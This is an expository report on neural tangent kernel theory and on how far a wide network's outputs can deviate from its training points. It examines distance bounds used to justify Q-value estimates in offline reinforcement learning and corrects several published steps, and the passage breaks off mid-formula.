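# What neural tangent kernel theory says about how far a trained network's outputs can stray from its training points

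## The question, and how a wide network becomes a kernel method

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. Training changes the parameters until the function's outputs are close to known values, called labels, at a set of training inputs. Training does not directly fix the outputs at new inputs, which are the outputs users mostly want. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a mathematical tool for working out how training affects those other outputs. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced it and showed that when a network's layers are very wide (contain very many units) and the training steps are very small, training becomes kernel regression, an older statistical method that is far easier to analyse. The fitted function then has an explicit formula, which can be used to prove limits on how much the function changes between one input and another.

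Researchers in reinforcement learning have since used these limits to argue that a network's estimates can be trusted to some extent at inputs that are close to the data but not in it. The central part of the argument is proved, but the argument also relies on many assumptions.

### Values for actions nobody took

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. The Q-function of a policy gives the expected discounted sum of future rewards after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. "Discounted" means that a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, for some γ below 1. An accurate Q-function makes the policy easy to improve, since the agent can prefer actions with higher values. When states and actions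 are continuous, no table can hold all the values, so engineers train a Q-network, a neural network whose input x = (s, a) is a state and an action joined into one vector.

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset, without further interaction with the environment. It is attractive when live trials are expensive or dangerous and records already exist. But the records cover only part of what could happen. An action is out-of-distribution (OOD) in a given state if the process that produced the dataset would never, or almost never, have taken it there.

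Training involves such actions almost immediately. For each recorded step, the label for the Q-network is the reward received plus γ times the value that a delayed copy of the network assigns to the next state and the action the current policy would take there. That action may not be in the data. If the network overestimates its value, the error enters the label and then spreads to the values of earlier states. The policy favours high values, so it also shifts towards the overrated action. An offline agent has no access to the environment, so it can't correct the estimate by trying the action and receiving a lower reward than expected.

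Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, sort the usual remedies into methods that keep the policy close to the recorded actions, methods that lower the values of out-of-distribution (OOD) actions, and methods that avoid evaluating OOD actions altogether. They consider all of these too cautious. In one of their test problems, an agent stands on a line from −10 to 10, moves by up to 1 either way per step, and earns more the closer it gets to 10. Each input is a point in a plane, with position on one axis and move on the other. Suppose the dataset contains a move of +0.2 from position 3, the policy selects a move of +0.9 from the same position, and no recorded pair is closer to the selected pair. The nearest-point distance d, the Euclidean distance from an input to the closest training input, is then 0.7.

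The question is how far the network's output at the new pair can be from its output at the recorded one. NTK theory bears on this difference, called the deviation, rather than on the error, which is the difference between the network's output and the true value at the new pair. A network can have no deviation and a large error if the true value changes sharply between the two points or if the output at the recorded pair was already wrong.

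### What a training step does to other outputs

Let w be the vector of all parameters and f(x; w) the output, a single number. The training inputs are x₁, …, xₙ and their labels y₁, …, yₙ. The squared error is

ℓ(w) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)².

Gradient descent repeatedly moves w a short way in the direction in which ℓ falls fastest. As the steps shrink towards zero, the sequence of steps becomes a continuous motion, called gradient flow:

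dw/dt = −∇ℓ(w) = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ; w).

Here ∇f(x; w) is the parameter gradient at x, the list of rates at which the output at x responds to a change in each parameter. The chain rule gives the resulting motion of the output at any input x, whether or not x belongs to the training set:

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(xᵢ)⟩ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

The inner product in this sum, between the network's parameter gradients at two inputs, is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how far a training step on xᵢ moves the output at x. Correcting the output at xᵢ also moves the output at x in the same direction when the kernel is large, and has no immediate effect on it when the kernel is zero.

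Now let x run over the training inputs themselves. Collect the network's outputs there in a vector u(t), the labels in a vector y, and the kernel values for all pairs of training inputs in an n × n matrix H(t). Then

du/dt = −H(t)(u − y).

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) state this as a lemma in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* and prove it by differentiation alone. The equation holds at any width. The only idealisation so far is treating training as continuous motion instead of separate steps.

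It is still not an equation one can solve, because H(t) depends on the parameters and the parameters move. Width removes that difficulty.

### Why the kernel stops moving

The two-layer network that Li and colleagues assume in their proofs shows the mechanism. It has m hidden units and the output

f(x; w) = √(2/m) Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x),

where wⱼ holds the incoming weights of unit j and vⱼ is its outgoing weight. The function max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. All weights start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

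Multiplying out the gradients shows that the kernel is an average over the m hidden units. At the start of training the terms in this average are random and independent, so for large m the kernel settles at its expected value. During training, the derivative of the output with respect to any one weight carries a factor of order 1/√m, so each weight moves by about that order. Each term in the average therefore barely changes, and neither does the kernel. The output still changes because it sums m contributions, each shifting by about 1/√m and entering with a factor of about 1/√m, so the total change does not shrink as m grows. A very wide network can therefore fit its labels while its kernel stays almost the same.

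Jacot and colleagues proved both halves of this sketch for fully connected networks of any depth: the kernel at the start tends to a fixed, non-random kernel, and it stays there during training. Their proof lets the layers become infinitely wide one after another, covers a finite training time, and for the second half assumes an activation function smoother than the ReLU. Arora and colleagues removed those restrictions with a theorem for ReLU networks whose hidden layers all have the same large but finite width and whose training continues indefinitely. If the width is large enough, then with high probability over the random start, the network's output at any given test point of unit length is as close as one likes to the kernel formula. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) compared the network with its first-order Taylor expansion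 in the parameters around their starting values. They proved that, throughout training, the outputs of the network and of this linear model differ by at most a constant times 1/√m.

The NTK regime is the limit of infinite width and infinitesimal training steps, in which the kernel stays fixed during training. We need experiments to tell how close a network of ordinary width comes to this limit.

### The trained function

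Let K be the fixed matrix that H(t) has become. The equation du/dt = −K(u − y) is linear, and its solution is

u(t) − y = e^(−Kt) (u(0) − y).

The remaining misfit decays exponentially, quickly along eigenvectors of K with large eigenvalues and slowly along those with small ones. Provided every eigenvalue is positive, it goes to zero and the network reproduces all its labels. Substituting this into the equation for a general input and integrating over all of training time gives the trained function. For a network whose output is zero everywhere at the start, it is

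f(x) = K(x, X) K⁻¹ y,

where K(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and the n training inputs. This is kernel regression with no penalty term. Written out, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ) with weights α = K⁻¹y: every training input contributes a copy of the kernel centred on itself, and the weights are whatever makes the sum pass through the labels.

This derivation used large width twice, to make the initial kernel non-random and to keep it fixed during training. It used small steps once, to replace gradient descent with gradient flow, but that assumption matters less. Lee and colleagues also give the infinite-width solution for ordinary steps of size η. Powers of I − ηK replace the matrix exponential, and the end point is the same. Their theorem requires η to be below 2/(λmin + λmax), where λmin and λmax are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of K, so the step size need not vanish.

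K must be invertible, which is an assumption about the data as well as the kernel. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel is positive definite on the unit sphere for networks with at least one hidden layer and a non-polynomial activation, so K is invertible for any set of distinct inputs of length one. K is not invertible if the training set contains the same input twice, because two of its rows are then identical. It is also not invertible if two inputs lie on the same ray from the origin and the network has no bias terms (constants added to a unit's input), as in the two-layer example, because one row is then a multiple of the other. Most theorems in the field assume that the smallest eigenvalue of K is positive.

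### The two-layer kernel in closed form

For the two-layer ReLU network one can compute the expected value exactly. Let θ be the angle between the inputs x and x′. As Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, set out,

K(x, x′) = ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ κ(cos θ), with κ(cos θ) = 2 cos θ (1 − θ/π) + (sin θ)/π.

The formula is the sum of two parts, one for each layer of weights. The gradient with respect to a hidden unit's incoming weights is non-zero only when the unit is active, meaning wⱼ·x is positive. A randomly drawn unit is active at both inputs with probability (π − θ)/2π. The factor √(2/m) in the output doubles the average over units, so the incoming weights contribute twice that probability times the inner product of x and x′, which equals ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ cos θ (1 − θ/π). The outgoing weights contribute twice the expected product of the unit's two activations, which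 equals ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ [cos θ (1 − θ/π) + (sin θ)/π]. For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues derived a recursion that gives the kernel layer by layer.

For two unit-length inputs, κ is 2 when they coincide, about 0.94 when the angle θ between them is 60 degrees, 0.32 at 90 degrees, and 0 when they point in opposite directions. If the training set is a single unit-length input with label 1, the trained output at another unit-length input is κ/2, which is 0.47 at 60 degrees, 0.16 at 90 degrees, and 0 in the opposite direction. The training point's influence therefore fades steadily with angle. Near θ = 0, κ falls in proportion to θ rather than θ², so it has a sharp peak where a smoother kernel would have a rounded one. The shape of this peak determines what kind of smoothness the trained function can have.

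### Feature map, function norm and the least-norm property

Any kernel of this kind can be written as an inner product, K(x, x′) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩, where the feature map Φ sends each input to a vector, usually one with infinitely many entries. At finite width, Φ(x) is the vector of parameter gradients at the start of training. In the limit, the trained function is linear in the features, f(x) = ⟨Φ(x), β⟩, and training adjusts the coefficient vector β while the features stay fixed.

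The functions one can write in this way form a space, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel. The function norm, written ‖f‖, is the size of a function in that space: the length of the shortest β that produces it. For two inputs x and x′ the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖,

and any limit on the deviation needs both factors, the size of the trained function and the distance between two inputs after the feature map has acted on them. The distance bound that Li and colleagues use comes from putting an estimate of the second factor, in terms of d, into this inequality.

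What is the function norm of a trained network? Infinitely many functions in the space pass through all the labels, and gradient flow from a zero start ends at the one with the smallest norm. The reason is short. In feature space the flow reads

dβ/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) Φ(xᵢ),

so β only ever moves along the feature vectors of training inputs. Starting from zero, it ends as a combination Σᵢ αᵢ Φ(xᵢ), and fitting the labels forces α = K⁻¹y, the kernel-regression weights again. Let β + δ be any other vector that fits the same labels. Then ⟨δ, Φ(xᵢ)⟩ = 0 for every i, which makes δ perpendicular to β, and by Pythagoras ‖β + δ‖² = ‖β‖² + ‖δ‖². Every rival is longer. The squared length of β itself is αᵀKα, so

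‖f‖ = √(yᵀK⁻¹y).

Li and colleagues take this least-norm property as a lemma from *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). The explicit formula contains only the training data and the kernel, so someone with a dataset and enough computing power can evaluate it.

The function norm ‖f‖ grows when nearby training inputs have conflicting labels. Suppose two inputs have unit length and labels +1 and −1. If they are at right angles, the norm is about 1.1. If they are one degree apart, it rises to about 18.5, because the function has to go from +1 to −1 over a tiny distance. With both labels +1 at the same separation, the norm is only 0.7. Such conflicts can arise in offline reinforcement learning, where two nearly identical recorded pairs can lead by chance to very different next states and so to different labels. A few of these conflicts loosen every guarantee that has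 ‖f‖ as a factor. The same quantity appears in some results on average accuracy. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) cites a theorem by Cao and Gu in which the bound on a deep network's generalisation error is proportional to the square root of yᵀK⁻¹y divided by the number of samples.

### The random start

All of this assumed a network with zero output before training. A network with ordinary random weights begins as some random function f₀. Repeating the integration with that start gives the formula that Jacot and colleagues obtained:

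f(x) = K(x, X) K⁻¹ y + [ f₀(x) − K(x, X) K⁻¹ f₀(X) ],

where f₀(X) is the vector of initial outputs at the training inputs. The bracket is what training leaves behind of the initial function. It is zero at every training input, where the network has learned its label whatever it started from. Elsewhere it generally is not, and two networks that differ only in their random start will disagree there.

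In the limit of infinite width f₀ is a draw from a Gaussian process with mean zero, meaning that its values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The bracket then also averages to zero over random starts, and the mean trained output is exactly the kernel formula. Many theorems for this reason concern the average over initialisations. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, for instance, state their main bounds for the expected output. (Their printed formula for a single trained network has f₀ at the test input where f₀ at the training inputs belongs; the slip drops out of the average.)

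The alternative is to make the network's initial output zero, or close to it. Arora and colleagues multiply the output by a small constant, which makes the initial function small everywhere. *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2024) describes building the network from two copies with identical initial weights and outputting their difference divided by √2. The copies cancel exactly at the start and diverge during training, and the kernel is the same as for one copy. Li and colleagues assume that the initial output is zero in their derivation for Q-networks.

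Chen and colleagues proved that for inputs of two or more dimensions, the limiting initial function lies outside the kernel's RKHS with probability one. Its RKHS norm is therefore infinite, and so is the trained network's, because the trained network retains part of the initial function. Read literally, an inequality with ‖f‖ on the right-hand side then gives no bound for a single network with standard initialization. Chen and colleagues also proved that this initialization reduces accuracy, because however smooth the true function is, the expected squared error on new inputs falls no faster than n^(−3/(D+3)), where n is the number of samples and D is the input dimension. At that rate with D = 20, halving the error takes about 200 times as much data. They conclude that NTK theory may not fully explain how well real networks perform.

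The problem looks less severe for the deviation. In the two-layer network, the covariance of f₀ is the part of the kernel that comes from the outgoing weights. Bietti and Mairal note that this part has a feature map with Lipschitz constant 1, so the root-mean-square difference between the values of f₀ at two inputs is at most the distance between the inputs. The initial function therefore adds to the deviation, but the deviation remains controlled. A guarantee for one particular network must still allow for this addition, which a guarantee for the average does not cover.

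### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A proof in the NTK regime covers every input and dataset that meets its assumptions, including inputs nobody would think to test, but it cannot show that a given Q-network meets those assumptions. Bietti and Mairal warn that networks of finite width are not in the RKHS of the limiting kernel and may lack the smoothness of functions in that space. Drawing conclusions about the error from a proof about the deviation also requires some information about the true values, such as how fast they change from one action to the next.

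Experiments on finite networks can show whether deviations follow the predicted pattern at particular widths and step sizes. One clear violation would show that the theory does not carry over to that setting, but agreement is weaker evidence, since any outputs that happen to vary slowly are compatible with an upper limit. In Q-learning, unlike ordinary regression, the labels come from the network and change as it learns, so separate theory is needed to establish which of the formulas above still hold. Computing the kernel at different points in an agent's training can directly test the premise that it stays fixed.

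Benchmark scores are the least direct evidence for the theorem. They can show that an algorithm allowing out-of-distribution (OOD) actions near the data collects more reward than its rivals on a given set of tasks. But the algorithm combines several design choices, and it may do well for reasons unrelated to the inequality that inspired it.

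## The proof that outputs near a training point stay close to its output

Let x be any input, x* the nearest training input, d the distance between them, and r the smaller of the two lengths ‖x‖ and ‖x*‖. For the two-layer ReLU network in the NTK regime, with zero output before training, the trained function satisfies

|f(x) − f(x*)| ≤ √(yᵀK⁻¹y) · (√(r d) + 2d).

This is the distance bound. Its left side is the deviation. On the right, the function norm √(yᵀK⁻¹y) depends only on the training data, and the bracket depends only on where x and x* lie. The proof first estimates how far the feature map moves when the input moves, which takes up nearly all of the proof. It then applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and takes the nearest training input as the second point.

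For small d, the square root is the larger term in the bracket (the two terms are equal at d = r/4). A function is Hölder-1/2 smooth if its change is at most a multiple of the square root of the distance. The Lipschitz property is stronger because it limits the change to a multiple of the distance itself. Halving the permitted deviation requires halving the distance to the data under a Lipschitz bound, but cutting it to a quarter under a square-root bound.

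### Where the square root comes from

The square root comes from hidden units that switch on or off between two inputs. If the inputs x and x′ have unit length and an angle θ between them, a randomly drawn unit is active at exactly one of them with probability θ/π. Bietti and Mairal write φ₀ for the part of the feature map that records which units are active. Its kernel is 1 − θ/π, so

‖φ₀(x) − φ₀(x′)‖² = 2 − 2(1 − θ/π) = 2θ/π.

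The squared distance is proportional to the share of units that switch, and that share is proportional to the angle, so the distance grows like the square root of the angle. A unit that switches makes a full jump, however small the angle. Widening the network makes the share of units that switch more predictable, but the jumps are just as abrupt.

For the whole two-layer kernel, with both layers of weights trained, the closed form gives

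‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖² = 4 − 4 cos θ (1 − θ/π) − (2 sin θ)/π ≈ 2θ/π + 2θ² for small θ.

The linear term comes from the switching units. The squared feature distance divided by θ² is about 2/(πθ), which grows without limit as the inputs approach each other. No constant multiple of the input distance therefore bounds the feature distance for all pairs of inputs, so the feature map is not Lipschitz. The table illustrates this with values calculated for this report from the closed form.

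| Angle θ (radians) | Distance d | Exact feature distance | Bracket √d + 2d | Feature distance ÷ d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.959 | 1.411 | 2.897 | 1.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.288 | 0.516 | 2.88 |
| 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0810 | 0.120 | 8.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.00100 | 0.0253 | 0.0336 | 25.3 |

The last column would level off if the map were Lipschitz. The bracket is twice the exact feature distance at one radian and a third larger than it at a thousandth of a radian.

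When all the weights of a ReLU network are trained, its feature map is not Lipschitz because the ReLU has a kink. Bietti and Mairal prove that the feature map is Lipschitz on the unit sphere if the activation is twice differentiable and its derivatives satisfy a mild size condition. For the softplus function log(1 + eᵘ), a smooth version of the ReLU, the constant is about 1.75. A ReLU network also has a Lipschitz feature map if only its outgoing weights are trained, because the gradient then no longer includes the switching states.

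However, a smoother feature map requires a function with a larger norm to fit the same labels, which offsets the benefit of the smoothness. Suppose the training set has two unit-length inputs 0.01 radians apart, with labels +1 and −1. The function norm is about 24.7 when both layers are trained and about 200 when only the outgoing weights are trained, which gives the smoother feature map. The permitted change between the two points is exactly 2 in both cases.

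### The estimate for inputs of any length

The bracket in the distance bound is Proposition 4 of Bietti and Mairal:

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ ≤ √(min(‖x‖, ‖x′‖) · ‖x − x′‖) + 2‖x − x′‖.

The proof starts with inputs on the unit sphere, where the straight-line distance between them is 2 sin(θ/2). The ratio of the squared φ₀-distance to the straight-line distance is therefore θ/(π sin(θ/2)). This ratio rises from 2/π as θ approaches 0 to 1 at θ = π, so ‖φ₀(x) − φ₀(x′)‖² ≤ ‖x − x′‖ for unit-length inputs. The paper's appendix mistakenly gives the lower value as 1/2π, but this doesn't affect the result.

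Now let the inputs have any non-zero lengths, with ‖x‖ ≤ ‖x′‖. Whether a unit is active depends only on the direction of the input. Shrinking both inputs to unit length reduces their distance to at most ‖x − x′‖/‖x‖, and therefore

‖φ₀(x) − φ₀(x′)‖² ≤ ‖x − x′‖/‖x‖.

The full feature vector Φ(x) has two parts. For the incoming weights it holds a copy of x for every unit, multiplied by that unit's state. For the outgoing weights it holds the units' activations, φ₁(x), and this map has Lipschitz constant 1. One can travel from Φ(x) to Φ(x′) in two moves:

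- Change the states and the activations to their values at x′, but leave the copies of x alone. The squared length of this move is ‖x‖² ‖φ₀(x) − φ₀(x′)‖² + ‖φ₁(x) − φ₁(x′)‖², which is at most ‖x‖ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x − x′‖². The move is therefore no longer than √(‖x‖ ‖x − x′‖) + ‖x − x′‖.
- Replace the copies of x by copies of x′. Since φ₀(x′) has length 1, this move has length ‖x − x′‖.

Adding the two lengths gives the proposition.

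The square root applies only to changes of direction. A two-layer ReLU network without bias terms is homogeneous, so multiplying an input by a positive number c multiplies the output by c. If x moves a distance d straight outwards from the origin, no unit switches, and the feature vector moves by exactly √2 d. A sideways move of the same length switches units because it changes the direction of x by an angle of about d/‖x‖. The squared feature distance is then about ‖x‖² · (2/π) · d/‖x‖ = 2‖x‖d/π, which is why the length of the input appears under the root.

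The bound does not depend on the units of measurement, because multiplying all inputs by 10 makes the bracket ten times larger and the function norm ten times smaller. It does depend on where the origin is. For example, recording a position on a scale from 0 to 20 instead of −10 to 10 changes the lengths of the inputs and the angles between them, which changes the kernel. A bias term in the hidden layer reduces this dependence. It has the same effect as appending a constant 1 to every input, which leaves the distances between inputs unchanged and keeps every input at least one unit from the origin.

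### From features to outputs

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the difference between two outputs is at most the function norm times the feature distance, and Proposition 4 bounds the feature distance. Setting x′ to the nearest training input x* completes the proof. The trained network reproduces its training labels, so f(x*) is the label at x*, and the bound places f(x) in an interval around that known label.

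The argument works for any training point x*, not just the nearest, so f(x) must lie in all the resulting intervals. The training point with the smallest Euclidean distance to x does not always give the narrowest interval. Suppose x has length 1, one training point lies 0.2 further out along the same ray, and a second has length 1 and lies at an angle of 0.15 radians to x. The second point is closer to x (0.15 against 0.2), but its feature vector is further from x's (0.37 against 0.28). Someone who can compute the kernel can use the exact feature distances and take the intersection of the intervals. The nearest-point version is less precise, but its formula contains only a Euclidean distance.

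### The constant in the published theorem

Li and colleagues used this argument to prove their Theorem 1, which extends the result to Q-functions. Their version has the same bracket, multiplied by C₁, which they describe as a finite constant. In the derivation, they define C₁ as the supremum of ‖β‖∞, the largest absolute value of any coordinate of the coefficient vector β.

That step is wrong as printed. Cauchy–Schwarz requires the length of β, which is the function norm, and the largest coordinate can be far smaller than the length. If β and the feature difference are both (1, 1), their inner product is 2, but the largest coordinate of β times the length of the difference is only √2. If both vectors have N coordinates, all equal to 1, these values become N and √N, so no constant factor can correct the inequality. A valid inequality uses the largest coordinate of one vector and the sum of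 the absolute coordinates of the other, but Proposition 4 does not bound that sum.

The printed step leads to a contradiction for wide networks. At width m, the coordinates of β are the amounts by which individual weights move during training, each of order 1/√m. The largest of them tends to zero as the width grows, while the feature distance between two fixed inputs does not. With these coordinates, the inequality would force an infinitely wide network to give the same output everywhere, even though, by the same theory, it fits any labels.

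The repair is to replace C₁ by √(yᵀK⁻¹y). The rest of the proof stands, and so does the shape of the theorem. But the factor in front is now something one has to know about the dataset. It is finite whenever K is invertible, and it is at most ‖y‖/√λmin, where λmin is the smallest eigenvalue of K. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to any two training points also gives a lower limit:

‖f‖ ≥ |yᵢ − yⱼ| / ‖Φ(xᵢ) − Φ(xⱼ)‖.

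One pair of close inputs with conflicting labels therefore loosens the bound even at inputs nowhere near that pair.

More data does not necessarily tighten the bound either. An extra training point can't increase the distance from any input to its nearest training point, but it adds a condition that the trained function must meet. The shortest β that meets more conditions can't be shorter than before, so the function norm stays the same or rises with every added point. If all the labels are values of some fixed function g in the kernel's space, g fits every dataset drawn from it, and the least-norm property guarantees ‖f‖ ≤ ‖g‖ however many points there are. With noisy labels there is no such ceiling. In Q-learning the labels change, so each function norm applies to only one round of fitting. Li and colleagues assume that the delayed copy of the network keeps the labels steady enough to treat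 each round as an ordinary regression problem.

### Two training points on a circle

A small example shows how large each of these quantities is. All its numbers are an original calculation from the closed-form kernel. Place two training inputs on the unit circle, at angles 0 and 1 radian, with labels +1 and −1. The kernel is 2 between an input and itself and 1.0045 between the two inputs, so

yᵀK⁻¹y = 2/(2 − 1.0045) = 2.009,

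and the function norm is 1.417. The trained function at angle t between the two points is

f(t) = 1.0045 · [k(t) − k(1 − t)],

where k(t) is the kernel value of two unit-length inputs t radians apart.

At t = 0.1 the prediction is 0.826. The nearest training point has the label 1, so the deviation is 0.174. Cauchy–Schwarz with the exact feature distance of 0.288 bounds the deviation by 0.409. The published bracket, with the corrected constant, gives a bound of 0.731, about four times the actual deviation.

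Moving the second training point from angle 1 to angle 0.01, without changing the number of points or their labels, raises the function norm to about 24.7, roughly 17 times its earlier value. The training point nearest t = 0.1 is now the one labelled −1.

| | Second point at angle 1 | Second point at angle 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Function norm | 1.417 | 24.7 |
| Nearest-point distance from angle 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
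| Prediction at angle 0.1 | 0.826 | −1.526 |
| Deviation | 0.174 | 0.526 |
| Limit from the exact feature distance | 0.409 | 6.67 |
| Limit from the distance bound | 0.731 | 11.8 |

The query point is slightly closer to the data than before, yet the distance bound is 16 times looser. A bound of 11.8 on the deviation is of no practical use when the labels have size 1. The network does behave worse, though not as badly as the bound allows. Its prediction at angle 0.1 lies outside the range of the labels, and at angle 1 it is about −4.0. The function has to fall by 2 within a hundredth of a radian, and it keeps falling beyond the second point.

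With the exact feature distance, the bound equals the actual change in output between the two training points in this example. Here β is a multiple of Φ(x₁) − Φ(x₂), the difference between their feature vectors, and Cauchy–Schwarz is an equality when its two vectors are parallel. The feature distance times the function norm is therefore exactly 2, the same as the actual change. A trained network attains the bound however far apart the two points are, so no inequality that uses only the function norm and the feature distance can be tighter for all datasets.

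The limit is loose in another sense. It covers every function of a given norm, and the function trained on one finite dataset is always smoother than the worst of them. A trained function is a weighted sum of copies of the kernel, and each copy has a sharp peak but no vertical slope. For unit-length inputs the kernel changes by at most about 1.32 per radian, which gives

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ 1.32 · θ · Σᵢ |αᵢ|,

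where the αᵢ are the kernel-regression weights. This is a Lipschitz bound. In the first dataset the deviation duly falls about tenfold, from 0.174 to 0.017, when the query point moves from angle 0.1 to angle 0.01, while the Cauchy–Schwarz limit falls only from 0.409 to 0.115.

The square-root bound from Cauchy–Schwarz is still useful because the Lipschitz bound depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which can be very large when nearby labels conflict. In the first dataset the sum is 2.0, and the Lipschitz bound permits a deviation of 0.27 at angle 0.1, which is tighter than Cauchy–Schwarz. In the second the sum is 609, and the Lipschitz bound permits 72, compared with 6.67 from Cauchy–Schwarz. The large weights have opposite signs and mostly cancel, but only the function norm takes this cancellation into account. In practice, one could compute both bounds and use the smaller.

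### What the convex hull contributes

Li and colleagues state their theorem separately for interpolated and extrapolated inputs. An interpolated input lies in the convex hull of the dataset, the smallest convex region that contains every recorded state–action pair. They conclude that Q-networks interpolate well but extrapolate poorly, which motivates the distance-based algorithm they build on the theorem.

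The proof supports this distinction much less than the statement suggests. The inequality in terms of d is the same for both kinds of input. For interpolated inputs, the proof has one further line, which replaces d with B, the diameter of the dataset (the largest distance between any two recorded pairs). This step is valid because a point in the hull is never further than B from the data. But many points outside the hull are also within B of the data, and B doesn't measure how well the data fill the space between the extremes.

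The paper's own line-walking task, whose inputs are pairs of a position and a move, shows that the distance bound can be looser inside the convex hull than outside it. A dataset could densely cover positions from −10 to −5 and from 5 to 10, with moves between −0.5 and 0.5, and have nothing in the middle. The pair (1, 0.4) is then inside the hull, but the nearest data are 4 units away. The pair (7, 0.8) is outside the hull, since no recorded move exceeds 0.5, but there are data 0.3 units away. The bracketed term in the bound is 10.1 for the inside pair and 2.05 for the outside pair. The function norm is the same for both, so the bound permits about five times as much deviation for the inside pair. Using the diameter, which is about 20, raises the inside pair's bracketed term to 44.7.

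The hull argument can be sharpened slightly. If x is a weighted average of data points, the same weighted average of its squared distances to those points is at most B²/2, so at least one of them lies within B/√2 of x. This improves the hull version by a factor of at most √2, and the bound still depends only on the diameter B. A single outlier can greatly enlarge the hull, but it brings data closer only to inputs near it.

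The distinction between interpolation and extrapolation has some basis, since a point outside the data's convex hull can be arbitrarily far from the data, while a point inside cannot. In many datasets, a typical interpolated point may well be closer to the data than a typical extrapolated one, but this depends on the dataset and has to be checked by measuring distances. The theorem supports trusting a Q-value near recorded data, whether inside or outside the hull, but only in the sense that the Q-value stays close to the network's output at the training point, not that it is close to the true value.

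### Does the square root survive in deeper networks?

Li and colleagues write about deep Q-functions, but their proof assumes a network with a single hidden layer. One published estimate suggests that the guarantee could be much weaker for deeper networks. In *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel Functions*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) prove that the kernel for a ReLU network with L hidden layers is Hölder continuous on bounded sets with exponent 2^(−L), so a change of size d in the inputs changes the kernel by at most a multiple of d raised to the power 2^(−L).

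This exponent applies to the kernel. The exponent for the feature map is half as large, because the squared feature distance is a sum of two differences of kernel values. With three hidden layers, the kernel's exponent is 1/8 and the feature map's is 1/16. A distance bound with such an exponent would be almost useless, because bringing a point a hundred times closer to the data would only reduce the permitted deviation to three quarters of its value, whereas with the square root it falls to a tenth.

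The estimate is correct but far from tight. The proof builds the deep kernel by composing simpler functions, one per layer. Each function has exponent 1/2 on its own, and exponents multiply under composition. The estimate was needed only as a lemma for a different theorem, which shows that wide networks approach kernel regression uniformly over a bounded region. Any positive exponent was enough for that, so there was no reason to look for the best one.

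Multiplying the exponents doesn't account for how a ReLU layer changes angles. If θ is the angle between two inputs and u is its cosine, the cosine after one wide layer is κ₁(u), where κ₁ is the part of the two-layer kernel that comes from the outgoing weights. The slope of κ₁ is 1 − θ/π, which lies between 0 and 1, so κ₁(u) ≥ u and the angle between the two hidden representations is never larger than θ. Some units switch in each layer, but their share is at most θ/π. The contributions from different layers add up instead of compounding.

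One can turn this into a bound. For unit-length inputs the kernel with L hidden layers is a sum of L + 1 products, and these contain L(L + 1)/2 switching factors in all. Each factor falls short of 1 by at most θ/π. Summing the shortfalls gives

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖² ≤ L(L + 1) θ/π + (L + 1) ‖x − x′‖².

For L = 1 the leading term is the familiar 2θ/π. For L = 3 it is 12θ/π, which makes the feature distance at small angles about 2.4 times larger. The square root remains, and depth affects only its multiplier. Homogeneity extends the estimate to inputs of any length:

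‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ ≤ √(½L(L + 1) · min(‖x‖, ‖x′‖) · ‖x − x′‖) + 2√(L + 1) ‖x − x′‖.

These two inequalities are original to this report, but their leading term agrees with a published expansion. In *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS*, Chen and Xu (2020) expand the deep ReLU kernel near u = 1 and find a term in √(1 − u) at every depth, with a coefficient proportional to L(L + 1). Since √(1 − u) is close to θ/√2 for small angles, this term is also linear in the angle.

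The function norm also changes with depth, so a larger feature distance does not by itself mean that deeper networks deviate more. For two training inputs with labels +1 and −1, the norm multiplied by the feature distance between the inputs is 2 at every depth, as it is for one hidden layer.

The expansion is part of Chen and Xu's proof that, on the unit sphere, the ReLU NTK of every depth has the same function space as the Laplace kernel, e^(−c‖x − x′‖), where c > 0 is fixed. The Laplace kernel has a sharp peak like the NTK's. Its squared feature distance is 2 − 2e^(−cd), which is at most 2cd, so every function in its space is Hölder-1/2 smooth. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (Geifman et al., 2020) had already shown that, on the sphere, the two-layer ReLU NTK has the same function space as the Laplace kernel and that the spaces of deeper ReLU NTKs contain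 it. This left open whether the deeper kernels also admit rougher functions, which Chen and Xu's result rules out.

Equality of the spaces matters here because of a classical lemma. If the space of one kernel is contained in that of another, then some constant γ exists such that the norm in the larger space is at most γ times the norm in the smaller one. A function f in the space of a deep ReLU kernel therefore satisfies

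|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ γ ‖f‖ √(2c ‖x − x′‖),

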